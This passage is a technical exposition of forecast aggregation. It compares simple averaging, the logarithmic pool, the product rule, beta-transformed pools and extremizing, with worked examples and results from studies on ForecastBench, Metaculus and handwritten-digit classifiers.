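Most of the gain from repeated runs comes from the first few. On a separate set of 1,610 questions, the AIA system's score fell sharply between one run and five but only modestly between five and fifteen, as the formula for similar members predicts. By the same formula, an unlimited number of runs on the 498 questions would have lowered the score only to about 0.1135.

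An average of different models sometimes beats the best of them. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,121 pairs from 70 models on ForecastBench, with more than 1,000 shared questions in each comparison. The simple mean did at least as well as both members in 736 pairs, or 66%. In the other 34%, the difference between the members' scores must have been more than half the mean squared gap between their probabilities. The pairs excluded the strongest model in each comparison, and only 6% of the averages matched or beat that model.

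An average can also be much better than its members and still be a bad forecast. Some of the questions in Douven's main test had been settled before the models' training ended, so the models may have learned the answers. On 94 questions settled later, the average of the fifteen models had a Brier score of 0.313, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by always forecasting one half.

The guarantee also doesn't mean that averaging is the best way to combine forecasts. In a survey of the general public on the 498 ForecastBench questions, with about 49 answers to each, the mean forecast scored 0.159 and the median 0.145. A few extreme answers can move the mean a lot but barely move the median. The difference was much smaller among expert forecasters, whose mean forecast scored 0.1123 and median 0.1110.

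### Does more disagreement make an average better?

The political scientist Scott Page popularised the same identity as the "diversity prediction theorem". *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that the identity is a version of Pythagoras's theorem, and that greater diversity is not enough to make the error small, though people often take the identity to mean that a more diverse group will be more accurate. Suppose two members both forecast 0.7 and the event happens. Their average has a squared error of 0.09. If one of them switches to 0.3, the disagreement rises from 0 to 0.04, but the members' mean squared error rises from 0.09 to 0.29, so the average forecast, now 0.5, has a squared error of 0.25.

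Experiments with estimates of quantities support the objection. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (Nobre and Fontanari, 2020) reports experiments in which people guessed the number of candies in a jar, the length of a strip of paper and the number of pages in a book. Each time, the average was more accurate than most individual guesses, but its error had no significant correlation with the diversity of the guesses. In the data analysed in *Wisdom of crowds* (Reia and Fontanari, 2020), greater diversity went with larger errors, as one would expect if people disagree more about harder questions.

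The claim that disagreement helps is defensible only if the members' accuracy is held fixed. Krüger says that for a given average performance and given weights, more disagreement is better. With yes-or-no events, this means that members make their large errors on different cases. Douven similarly uses "diversity" to mean that errors are weakly correlated across members, and agrees with the critics that the identity alone cannot show that adding diversity improves accuracy.

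Douven's figures show that adding models can increase disagreement and still make the average forecast worse. The ten commercial models had a mean score of 0.320 on the 208 questions, and their average forecast scored 0.254, so their disagreement was about 0.066. Adding the five small models raised the disagreement to about 0.076, but it also raised the members' mean score to 0.342, and the average forecast worsened to 0.266. Extra disagreement helps only if it exceeds the increase in the members' average error, and *LoMETab* (2026) applies this same test to neural networks for tabular data.

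The identity is therefore a good reason to prefer an average to a randomly picked member, but it doesn't justify adding a weak forecaster just because they disagree with the others. Past outcomes can show whether such a forecaster improves the average.

### When the average is exactly right

None of this shows that the average is the correct probability. It is correct when exactly one of several cases applies, each forecast is the probability under one of them, and the weights are the probabilities of the cases. The ambiguous question from the first section is an example. Tammet and colleagues suggest one about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. With equally likely readings, and probabilities of 0.30 under the first and 0.80 under the second,

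P(yes) = 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.55

If the first reading had a probability of 0.8, the answer would be 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.40. Tammet and colleagues simulated the equal case with five pairs of forecasts, and the observed frequencies matched the average each time.

A forecast of 0.55 has an expected Brier score of 0.2475. Forecasts of 0.30 and 0.80 each have an expected score of 0.31, which is higher by 0.0625, the disagreement between them. Learning which reading was meant would lower the expected score from 0.2475 to 0.185, also a difference of 0.0625.

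The same reasoning applies when a system retrieves several passages, only one of which is relevant, and estimates an answer from each. Each passage's weight must then be the probability that it is the relevant one, so a plain average over the retrieved passages may be wrong. The reasoning also applies to a set of statistical models if one of them is true and nobody knows which, but that assumption is implausible for a hundred trees in a random forest. For most ensembles, the reason to average is that it lowers the Brier score, not that the result is exact.

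Averaging gives the wrong answer when the forecasts rest on separate evidence about the same case. In the coin example, two reports of 2/3 from separate flips average to 2/3, but the right answer is 4/5. No choice of weights can produce 4/5, because a weighted average cannot exceed the highest forecast. This is one reason averages tend to be underconfident.

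## Multiplying odds and averaging log-odds

When two forecasters who had seen separate coin flips both reported 2/3, the right answer was 4/5, which no average of their forecasts can produce. The product rule gets this answer by multiplying their odds. Each forecast has odds of 2, so the product is 4, which corresponds to a probability of 4/5. If both forecasters had seen the same flip, the right answer would have been 2/3. The logarithmic pool gives that answer because it averages the log-odds of the forecasts and turns the average back into a probability.

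Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, so the two rules belong to one family. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-odds of two forecasts, then

combined log-odds = w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂

The product rule gives every forecast a weight of 1, while the logarithmic pool gives each of m forecasts a weight of 1/m, or 1/2 when there are two. The pool can also have unequal weights, as long as they sum to one.

For example, forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6 have odds of 9 and 1.5. The product rule gives odds of 13.5, which is a probability of 0.931. The logarithmic pool gives odds of √13.5, or 3.67, which is a probability of 0.786. The average of the two probabilities is 0.75.

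With three or more classes, the product rule multiplies the probabilities class by class and rescales them to sum to one. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean for each class and rescales the same way. For example, forecasts of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) become (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) under the product rule and (0.38, 0.43, 0.19) under the logarithmic pool. Their simple average is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

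The product rule is also called multiplicative pooling, "upco" or a product of experts, and the logarithmic pool is also called geometric pooling or the geometric mean of odds.

### The six cases again

The table applies the rules to Classifiers A and B.

| Case | Outcome | A | B | Average | Logarithmic pool | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.786 | 0.931 |
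| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.700 | 0.710 | 0.857 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.250 | 0.247 | 0.097 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.214 | 0.069 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.045 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.750 | 0.753 | 0.903 |
| Brier score | | 0.1450 | 0.1717 | 0.1467 | 0.1393 | 0.1429 |

Both rules scored better than A, but the average did not. The product rule did best on the first five cases, where its squared errors add up to 0.041, compared with 0.268 for the logarithmic pool and 0.318 for the average. In case 6, the event did not happen, but the classifiers gave it probabilities of 0.7 and 0.8, which the product rule combined into 0.903. That case accounts for 95% of the product rule's total squared error. If the event had happened, the product rule's Brier score over all six cases would have been 0.008, compared with 0.055 for the logarithmic pool and 0.063 for the average.

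### Deriving the product rule from Bayes' theorem

Tammet and colleagues list three premises under which the product rule gives exactly the right probability. The reports must be calibrated, the sources must have started from the same prior (the probability before seeing any evidence), and their evidence must be independent given the outcome. The last premise means that once the outcome is known, one source's evidence carries no further information about the other's.

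In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem is

odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event happens, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event does not. If the two sources' evidence is independent given the outcome, the likelihood ratio for both pieces together is the product of the separate ones, L₁ × L₂. A calibrated source with odds o₁ has already multiplied the prior odds by L₁, so L₁ is o₁ divided by the prior odds, and the same goes for L₂. Therefore

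combined odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ = (o₁ × o₂) / prior odds

If the prior is one half, the prior odds are 1 and this is the plain product rule. For any other prior, multiplying the two reports counts the prior twice, because each report already contains the prior odds, and the division removes the extra copy. With m sources, the rule must divide by the prior odds m − 1 times. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) derives the version for many classes, which divides each class's product by its own prior m − 1 times.

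The correction can be large. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) gives the example of three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. Without a correction, the product rule gives 8%. If the prior was 10%, the corrected answer is 87.5%, because the first forecast adds no evidence and the other two are both evidence that the hurricane will hit. Real weather models rely on many of the same observations, so even the corrected answer would probably be much too confident.

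The scores for the six cases above are based on a prior of one half. If A and B had both started from the base rate of one third, the correction would double all the combined odds. Doubling them would improve the forecasts for the two events, but it would raise the forecast for case 6 to 0.949 and worsen the Brier score to 0.161.

### Separate evidence may not be independent

The independence premise can fail even when forecasters see different evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) describes a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Two forecasters want the probability that it will land heads tomorrow. Each sees a different flip today, both flips land heads, and both report 2/3. The correct combined probability is 3/4, but the product rule gives 4/5.

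The forecasters saw separate flips, but both flips are evidence about the coin's hidden bias, and tomorrow's result would not reveal that bias. Even if we knew that the coin would land heads tomorrow, one head today would still make another head today more likely. In the earlier example with the basket, the event was that the coin had two heads. Knowing whether it did would tell us the exact chance of heads, so the flips were independent given the outcome and 4/5 was correct.

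### What happens if one source copies the other

Suppose two sources each report either 0.8 or 0.2, each is right 80% of the time, and the prior is one half. The table gives the expected Brier scores when their evidence is independent and when the second source copies the first.

| | Independent evidence | Copied evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Average | 0.131 | 0.160 |
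| Logarithmic pool | 0.131 | 0.160 |
| Product rule | 0.118 | 0.180 |

If the sources disagree, all three rules give 0.5. If both report 0.8, the average and the logarithmic pool give 0.8, while the product rule gives odds of 16, or 0.941. With independent evidence, the sources are both right in 64% of cases and both wrong in 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94.1% of the time (64/68). With copied evidence, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. The product rule is then overconfident in every case and scores worse than one source alone.

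Real sources usually fall in between. Suppose the second source copies the first in some cases and uses independent evidence in the rest. The product rule then has the better expected score if copying affects fewer than about 40% of cases.

*Performance-Agnostic Fusion of Probabilistic Classifier Outputs* (2020) describes adding or multiplying the probabilities as the default methods when all we know about the classifiers is that they were trained for the same task. Multiplying is riskier. In this example, it scores 0.014 better than averaging if the evidence is independent but 0.020 worse if it is copied, and classifiers trained for the same task often learn from the same data.

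### Which rule is exact in which setting

Tammet and colleagues simulated settings in which they knew how the reports and outcomes arose. They scored each rule by how much its logarithmic score exceeded that of the true probability, in bits (base-2 logarithms). The table includes two further settings, in which the reports are the chances that each of two attempts at a task will succeed and the event is that at least one does. If the attempts are independent, the probability of that event is the probabilistic sum, p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

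| Setting | Average | Logarithmic pool | Product rule | Probabilistic sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible readings of one question | 0 | 0.002 | 0.085 | 0.310 |
| Independent evidence, prior of one half | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0 | 0.276 |
| Independent evidence, both sources double their log-odds | 0.015 | 0 | 0.118 | 0.381 |
| Two independent attempts | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.269 | 0 |
| Two attempts, one succeeding whenever the other does | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.118 | 0.087 |

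The zeros follow from the algebra, and the simulations only check them. The other entries show how much a wrong choice loses, although their size depends on the reports the researchers simulated. With independent evidence, averaging loses 0.089 bits per case, about a fifth of what the product rule gains over always forecasting one half. In the betting game that Tammet and colleagues use to interpret these numbers, someone who relied on the average would have about half as much money after ten rounds as someone who knew the true probabilities. When the researchers changed the prior to 0.3, leaving out the correction lost 0.056 bits.

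No rule in the table is exact in the last setting, where the correct answer is the larger of the two reports. The combining rule of MYCIN, an early medical expert system, isn't exact in any of the five settings, but it came within 0.003 bits of the product rule for independent evidence.

The third row shows overconfidence. Suppose each source has evidence that justifies odds of 4 but reports odds of 16. The logarithmic pool gives √(16 × 16) = 16, which matches the product rule applied to the justified odds, 4 × 4. The sources' overstatement cancels the pool's understatement of their combined evidence. If the first source instead doubles its log-odds and the second halves them, weights of 1/2 and 2 recover the product rule's result exactly, while equal weights do not in general.

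The logarithmic pool is also exact when both sources report the same evidence correctly. Partly shared evidence is harder to combine. Tammet and colleagues tested sources that each relied on one shared observation and one of their own, with accuracies of 80% and 75%. The best equal weights were 0.6 each, between those of the logarithmic pool and the product rule, but the combined forecast still lost 0.044 bits per case.

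For example, suppose the shared observation is right 80% of the time and suggests that the event will happen, giving odds of 4. Each source also has its own observation, which is right 75% of the time and suggests that the event will not happen, multiplying the odds by 1/3. Both sources therefore report odds of 4/3, a probability of 0.571, but all three observations together give odds of 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9, a probability of 0.308. No positive weights on the log-odds can combine two forecasts above one half into a probability below one half, so the combiner also needs information about what evidence the sources share.

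The study covers only two sources, and the researchers always knew which setting applied. It does not show how to recognise the setting from data.

### Why the decisions at one half are the same

Measuring accuracy would have hidden many of these differences. Tammet and colleagues prove that with two forecasts, the average, the logarithmic pool and the uncorrected product rule are always on the same side of one half. The average is above one half exactly when p₁ + p₂ > 1. The product rule gives odds above 1 when

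p₁p₂ > (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Multiplying out the right side gives 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂, so this condition is equivalent to p₁ + p₂ > 1. The logarithmic pool's odds are the square root of the product rule's odds, so they exceed 1 in exactly the same cases.

The difference would affect users with other thresholds. In one simulation with independent evidence, a system decided whether to send each answer for human review, and the loss from a review was a fifth of the loss from releasing a faulty answer. Using the wrong rule raised the avoidable loss per answer from 0.165 to 0.182.

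With three forecasts, the rules can also give probabilities on different sides of one half. Forecasts of 0.05, 0.75 and 0.75 average to 0.517, but the logarithmic pool gives 0.438 and the product rule 0.321. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001) proved in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules* that arithmetic and geometric means are guaranteed to give the same label only when there are two classes and two classifiers.

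### Updating before or after combining

Suppose after A and B forecast 0.9 and 0.6, somebody finds new evidence that is three times as likely if the event does not happen as if it does. Updating on it divides the odds by 3. The table shows the final forecast if both sources update before their forecasts are combined, if only A does, and if the combiner updates the combined forecast.

| | Both sources update | Only A updates | The combiner updates |
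|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.542 | 0.675 | 0.500 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.551 | 0.680 | 0.551 |
| Product rule | 0.600 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the sources update on new evidence before their forecasts are combined or the combiner updates afterward. If every source divides its odds by 3, the pool divides its odds by 3 raised to the sum of the weights, which is also 3 because the weights sum to one. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) cites a proof that only logarithmic pools have it, among rules in which the combined probability of each class depends, apart from rescaling, only on the forecasts for that class.

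The product rule's weights sum to two, so it double-counts evidence that both sources have seen. But it gives the same answer whether one source or the combiner updates on new evidence, a property that *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) credits to the philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List. The logarithmic pool, by contrast, gives only half weight to evidence that just one of two sources has seen.

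Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, therefore recommend geometric pooling for opinions based on shared information and multiplicative pooling for opinions based on private information. They think linear pooling can be defended as a fair compromise between people but not as a way of getting closer to the truth. Their objection to linear pooling is too strong when the forecasts answer different readings of a question, because the linear average is then exactly right.

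Neyman interprets the logarithmic pool as what a single forecaster with evidence of average strength would report. On the log-odds scale, each source's forecast is the prior plus the strength of its evidence, so averaging the forecasts gives the prior plus the average strength of the evidence. The prior is counted only once, so the pool needs no correction for it.

### One forecast near zero

Log-odds have no lower limit, so one extreme forecast can dominate the logarithmic pool. Suppose four of five sources give an event probability 0.9 and the fifth gives it 0.0001. The average of the five probabilities is 0.72, and the logarithmic pool is 0.48. If the fifth forecast drops to 0.000001, the average stays at 0.72 but the logarithmic pool falls to 0.27. A forecast of exactly 0 makes the pool 0 unless another source gives 1, in which case both the logarithmic pool and the product rule are undefined.

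Heskes, in *Selecting weighting factors in logarithmic opinion pools*, considers this a drawback only if the sources have not estimated their probabilities carefully. A source with good reason to rule something out should overrule the others. But many classifiers output unjustified probabilities near 0. Tammet and colleagues kept all combined forecasts between 0.000001 and 0.999999 in their simulations, which avoids infinite logarithmic scores but does not stop one source from dominating.

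### An early defeat for the product rule

Kittler and colleagues showed in 1998 how much damage such forecasts can do. They trained four classifiers to read handwritten digits from US mail and tested them on 2,213 images. Individually, the classifiers got between 90.9% and 94.8% of the images right. Averaging their probabilities, which the paper calls the sum rule, raised this to 98.05%, and taking the median raised it to 98.19%. The product rule got 84.69% right, worse than any of the four classifiers.

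The product rule did badly mainly because a single classifier could rule out the correct digit by giving it a probability of zero. For some images, one classifier was certain of the right digit and another was certain that it was wrong. One of the four also gave zero to all ten digits whenever an image matched none of its stored patterns, so the product was zero for every digit and the rule could not choose between them. This was a flaw in that classifier's output, so the result exaggerates how badly the product rule would do with sensible probabilities.

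Kittler and colleagues also gave a more general explanation. If the true probability of a class is P and a classifier's estimate is off by e, the error multiplies the product by 1 + e/P, so the same error has a larger effect when P is small. An estimate of 0.01 instead of 0.02 halves the product but lowers the average of four forecasts by only 0.0025. They had derived the sum rule as a rough approximation to the product rule that holds when the evidence is weak, so they were surprised that it did better. They concluded that its resistance to errors more than made up for the poor approximation.

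Their other experiment checked people's identities by face, profile and voice, which were only weakly correlated. The sum rule had an error rate of 0.7%, while the product rule had 1.4%, the same as voice alone. The test had only 37 genuine users, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Both experiments measured only errors in labels or decisions, and a rule that gets more labels right can still have a worse Brier score.

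### Matching the pool to the score

Neyman and Roughgarden showed that every continuous proper score for a yes-or-no event has its own way of combining forecasts. Each such score comes from a convex curve G, as an earlier section explained. The combined forecast is the probability at which the slope of G equals the average of its slopes at the individual forecasts. For the Brier score, the slope is 2p − 1, so averaging slopes means averaging probabilities. For the logarithmic score, the slope is the log-odds, so averaging slopes gives the logarithmic pool.

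They proved that the matching pool always scores at least as well as a randomly picked source does on average, that the improvement is the same whichever outcome occurs, and that no other forecast guarantees as large an improvement. The table shows this for forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6. Negative numbers mean that the combined forecast scores worse than the sources do on average.

| | Logarithmic score, event happens | Logarithmic score, it does not | Brier score, event happens | Brier score, it does not |
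|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.020 | 0.223 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.0392 | −0.0329 |
| Product rule | 0.237 | −1.065 | 0.0802 | −0.2818 |

The result also solves the spherical score's problem with averaging. For the earlier forecasts of 0 and 0.4, the spherical score's own pool gives 0.247, which scores 0.034 better than the sources' average score whether or not the event happens.

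Neyman and Roughgarden suggest that someone's reasons for choosing a score are also reasons for choosing the matching pool. The logarithmic pool, like the logarithmic score, treats 0.01 and 0.001 as very different forecasts. If each is combined with a forecast of 0.5, the logarithmic pool gives 0.091 and 0.031, respectively. The average, like the Brier score, hardly distinguishes between them.

The guarantee for averaging concerns the worse of the two outcomes, however unlikely it is, so other rules can have a better expected Brier score. For the forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, the logarithmic pool has a better expected score than the average if the event's true probability is above 0.768, and the product rule has a better one than the average if that probability is above 0.841. Over the six cases, the logarithmic pool also had a better Brier score than the average.

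The guarantee also does not depend on what evidence the sources have. When two independent sources both report 0.8, the guaranteed improvement is zero because they agree. But the true probability is 0.941, and reporting that instead of 0.8 improves the expected Brier score by 0.020.

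## Why averages are underconfident and how to correct them

In the last example, two independent sources both reported 0.8, so their average was 0.8, although the right answer was 0.941. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that if calibrated forecasts sometimes differ, any weighted average of them with positive weights is uncalibrated and underconfident, meaning that it stays too close to the base rate.

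### Why the average cannot be calibrated

A short proof uses the members' disagreement from the ambiguity decomposition. Suppose every member is calibrated, and let E stand for the average over many cases. Among the cases that a member forecasts at 0.7, the outcome y averages 0.7, so pᵢy averages 0.49, which is also pᵢ². The same holds for every other forecast value, so E[pᵢy] = E[pᵢ²]. The weighted average over the members is

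E[p̄y] = Σᵢ wᵢE[pᵢ²]

The average of the squared forecasts exceeds the square of the average forecast by the members' mean squared disagreement, D. Therefore

E[p̄y] = E[p̄²] + D

If the pool were calibrated, E[p̄y] would equal E[p̄²], as the corresponding equality holds for each member's forecast. That is possible only if D is zero, which means the members always agree.

The equation also gives the direction of the error. Each member's mean forecast equals the base rate, so the pool's does too. Subtracting the squared base rate from both sides gives

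covariance of p̄ and y = variance of p̄ + D

The best straight line for predicting outcomes from the average forecast therefore has a slope of 1 + D/(variance of p̄), whereas calibrated forecasts have a slope of 1. If the slope is 1.5 and the average forecast is 0.1 above the base rate, the event's predicted frequency is 0.15 above the base rate. Krüger likewise shows that the amount of underconfidence depends on how much the members disagree.

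The average was exactly right for the question about "Cambridge", but the theorem does not cover that case because neither forecast was calibrated. The forecasts of 0.30 and 0.80 were probabilities under two different readings, and the event happened 55% of the time.

### Two forecasters with separate information

Ranjan and Gneiting illustrated the theorem with a simulation, which *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes again. Two independent random numbers, a and b, come from normal distributions centred on zero. The event's probability is Φ(a + b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so higher values of a and b make the event more likely. One forecaster sees only a and the other only b. Each reports the correct probability given what they have seen, so both are calibrated.

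If a and b each have a standard deviation of 1, the expected Brier scores are as follows.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Either forecaster alone | 0.196 |
| Average of the two | 0.169 |
| Average, with its distance from one half doubled | 0.142 |
| Someone who sees both a and b | 0.134 |

The disagreement here equals the variance of the average, so the slope is 2. This is why doubling the distance helps so much. Doubling can produce forecasts below 0 or above 1, and cutting them off at 0 and 1 would improve the score slightly further.

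*Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) measures underconfidence by comparing the actual Brier score with the score expected if the forecast probabilities were correct. In this example, the average's expected score is 0.223, but its actual score is 0.169. When the members are calibrated, this gap is always twice their disagreement.

This underconfidence is consistent with the earlier evidence that averaging works. An average is guaranteed to score at least as well as its members do on average, whether or not it is calibrated, and in this example averaging improves the score by 0.027. Real forecasters are also often overconfident, and averaging then corrects part of their error by pulling the forecast towards the middle. Gneiting and Ranjan consider this part of the reason for the linear pool's success.

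### The beta-transformed linear pool

The remedy that Ranjan and Gneiting proposed, and tried on rain forecasts for 29 US cities, is to average the forecasts and then pass the result through a fitted curve. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters control its shape:

combined forecast = F(w₁p₁ + … + wₘpₘ)

If both parameters are 1, the curve is the diagonal and leaves every probability unchanged. If both are 2, F(x) = 3x² − 2x³, which raises 0.7 to 0.784 and lowers 0.3 to 0.216. If both are one half, the curve lowers 0.9 to 0.795, which suits a pool that is still overconfident. Unequal parameters let the curve cross the diagonal somewhere other than one half.

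Applying a curve to the average can correct it, but cannot distinguish between sets of reports with the same average. In the simulation, the event's probability is 0.931 when both reports are 0.7, and 0.965 when the reports are 0.9 and 0.5. Both pairs average 0.7, so the beta-transformed pool with equal weights must give them the same probability.

### Extremizing the log-odds

Extremizing moves a combined forecast further towards 0 or 1. A common version multiplies the average log-odds by a factor a:

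combined log-odds = a × (ℓ₁ + … + ℓₘ)/m

A factor of 1 gives the logarithmic pool and a factor of m gives the uncorrected product rule, so other factors usually fall between 1 and m. For forecasts of 0.9 and 0.6, a factor of 1.5 gives 0.876, compared with 0.786 from the logarithmic pool and 0.931 from the product rule.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived an aggregator of this kind from a model of how experts estimate probabilities. It has a single parameter to fit, and it did better than several widely used aggregators on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts.

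Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why such a correction is needed. One reason is that the same error in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. Suppose the evidence justifies 0.9, but one forecaster's log-odds are too high by 1 and another's are too low by 1. They report 0.961 and 0.768, which average 0.864. This average is too low because the upward error changed the probability less than the downward one did. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.9 again, and the median of many such forecasts would also be about right.

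Their other reason is that forecasters allow for their own ignorance. A person who knows only part of the evidence should stay nearer the base rate than someone who knows all of it. If many people with different evidence all lean the same way, their combined evidence justifies more confidence than any of them has. This makes the mean, the median and the average log-odds all underconfident. Baron and colleagues suggest using the median to separate the two effects, since errors limited by the ends of the scale do not distort it.

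### Shared evidence

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää and colleagues, in the paper with the coin example, modelled the evidence as a pool of tiny pieces, each counting for or against the event. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. If two forecasters each see 30% of the pool and both report 0.7, the model gives these answers.

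| Share of each forecaster's evidence that the other also sees | Correct probability | Factor on the average log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.917 | 2.8 |
| Half | 0.775 | 1.5 |
| All | 0.700 | 1 |

Sharing half the evidence removes most of the case for extremizing. (With no shared evidence, the factor is even higher than the product rule's 2, because the two sums are independent beforehand but not once the outcome is known.)

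The correct probability is sometimes less extreme than the average. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which two experts forecast whether a borrower will default. Both initially consider every default rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, so their prior probability of default is 0.5. Each has seen the outcomes of two earlier loans, one of them shared. The first expert correctly reports 0.75, so both her loans must have defaulted. The second correctly reports 0.5, so only one of his did. That must be the shared loan, since both of hers defaulted. Two of the three loans therefore defaulted, which makes the correct probability 0.6. The average of the reports is 0.625 because it counts the shared default twice.

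If the experts had instead seen four different loans, the same reports would mean that three of the four had defaulted. The correct probability would be 0.667, and extremizing the average would be right. In another model, the correct forecast can be less extreme than the average even if the experts share no information.

Lichtendahl and colleagues also object that the beta curve is flat near 0 and 1, so it responds least when forecasts are extreme. In their models, the combined forecast should respond most to changes near 0 and 1 when experts' evidence is positively correlated, as it usually is.

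### Away from one half or away from the base rate

Many methods extremize away from one half. Lichtendahl and colleagues instead measure extremeness from the prior, which they treat as the base rate that everyone knows. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so they consider a 40% forecast there more extreme than a 30% one, even though 40% is closer to one half.

The choice can reverse the direction of the correction. If ℓ₀ is the log-odds of the base rate and ℓ̄ is the average log-odds of the forecasts, extremizing away from the base rate gives

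combined log-odds = ℓ₀ + a(ℓ̄ − ℓ₀)

Suppose several forecasters in Phoenix all give a 30% chance of rain. With a factor of 1.5, extremizing away from one half lowers the forecast to 22%, while extremizing away from the base rate raises it to 46%. If the forecasters had separate evidence, they all found reasons to expect more rain than usual, so lowering the forecast to 22% would move it in the wrong direction.

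Lichtendahl and colleagues developed combining rules that incorporate the base rate. They tested the rules on about a million US home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and on 72,983 used cars bought at auction, of which 12.3% were defective. The rules combined forecasts from a logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost. They report that the new rules were more accurate than existing methods on both data sets.

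### Overconfident members and small samples

Extremizing also makes the forecast worse when the members are overconfident. In the earlier example of sources that reported odds of 16 instead of 4, the logarithmic pool was already right at 0.941, and extremizing by a factor of 2 would raise it to 0.996.

A factor fitted to few outcomes may be wrong by chance. Suppose a pool is already calibrated and gives the likelier outcome a probability of 0.7 on each of 50 questions. That outcome should occur about 35 times, but 39 would not be unusual. If it occurs 39 times, the best-fitting factor is 1.5 instead of 1, and the next forecasts of 0.7 become 0.78. This worsens their expected Brier score by 0.006, about as much as extremizing improved the score in the test on Metaculus questions described below. Satopää and colleagues criticise extremizing on similar grounds. They say that forecasters start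 with an average whose assumptions are probably wrong, then correct it with ad hoc methods that are prone to overfitting and do not explain why the correction is needed.

### The dispute among platform users

People who use forecasting platforms have also argued about extremizing. Sevilla, who had recommended the logarithmic pool, doubted the case for extremizing because researchers had chosen the best factor after seeing the outcomes. In *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, Sevilla describes coming to support it after Neyman and Roughgarden derived a factor without using any data. Their factor multiplies the distance from a baseline and approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the number of forecasters grows.

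Sevilla tested it on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, of which 36% resolved "yes". All the forecasts in the table give recent predictions more weight.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Average log-odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Average log-odds, factor of 1.55 fitted to these questions | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, baseline of 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
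| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, baseline of 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The factor derived in advance did as well as the fitted one, so overfitting doesn't explain the gain from extremizing on these questions. The result for the 36% baseline is less certain, because nobody knew that figure until the questions had resolved. Sevilla found signs that the share of "yes" answers was fairly stable over time, but still recommended using a historical baseline more hesitantly. Giving recent predictions more weight helped more than extremizing. It lowered the score of the average log-odds from 0.130 to 0.116, nearly three times as much as extremizing then did.

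Neyman replied that the factor is optimal only for the worst case, in which an adversary chooses what each forecaster knows, and only if each additional forecaster adds less information than the last. That second condition fails when pieces of evidence are informative only in combination. Neyman also noted that the proof concerns estimates of quantities, and that extending it to log-odds was Sevilla's idea. Neyman suspects that forecasters who closely agree probably share more evidence, so their average needs less extremizing, and thinks the factor should ultimately come from data.

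### Recalibrating people's forecasts before or after averaging

Someone with past outcomes can recalibrate each forecast and then average, or average first and recalibrate the result. Researchers compared the two orders on data from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation System, a website where volunteers forecast world events. They used 176 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Greece would default on its debt by a certain date, with forecasts from 1,401 people. The correction was a straight line on the log-odds scale:

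corrected log-odds = γ × log-odds + τ

They fitted γ and τ on nine-tenths of the questions and scored the forecasts for the rest, repeating this until they had scored every question.

| Method | Brier score | Improvement on the simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities, then recalibrate | 0.120 | 21.9% |
| Recalibrate, then average the probabilities | 0.123 | 19.7% |
| Recalibrate, then average the log-odds | 0.112 | 26.7% |
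| Recalibrate each person separately, then average the probabilities | 0.141 | 8% |
| Recalibrate each person separately, then average the log-odds | 0.110 | 28.2% |

The separate corrections came from a hierarchical model, which gives each person their own curve but keeps it close to the group's if that person has answered few questions. The hierarchical model had the best average score, but the shared correction with log-odds did better on 131 of the 176 questions. The researchers concluded that the small gain did not justify the extra complexity.

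They also concluded that recalibration should come first when averaging log-odds. But if everyone has the same γ and τ, the order makes no difference, because averaging the corrected log-odds gives γ times the average log-odds, plus τ. The advantage over the other shared corrections must come from averaging log-odds instead of probabilities.

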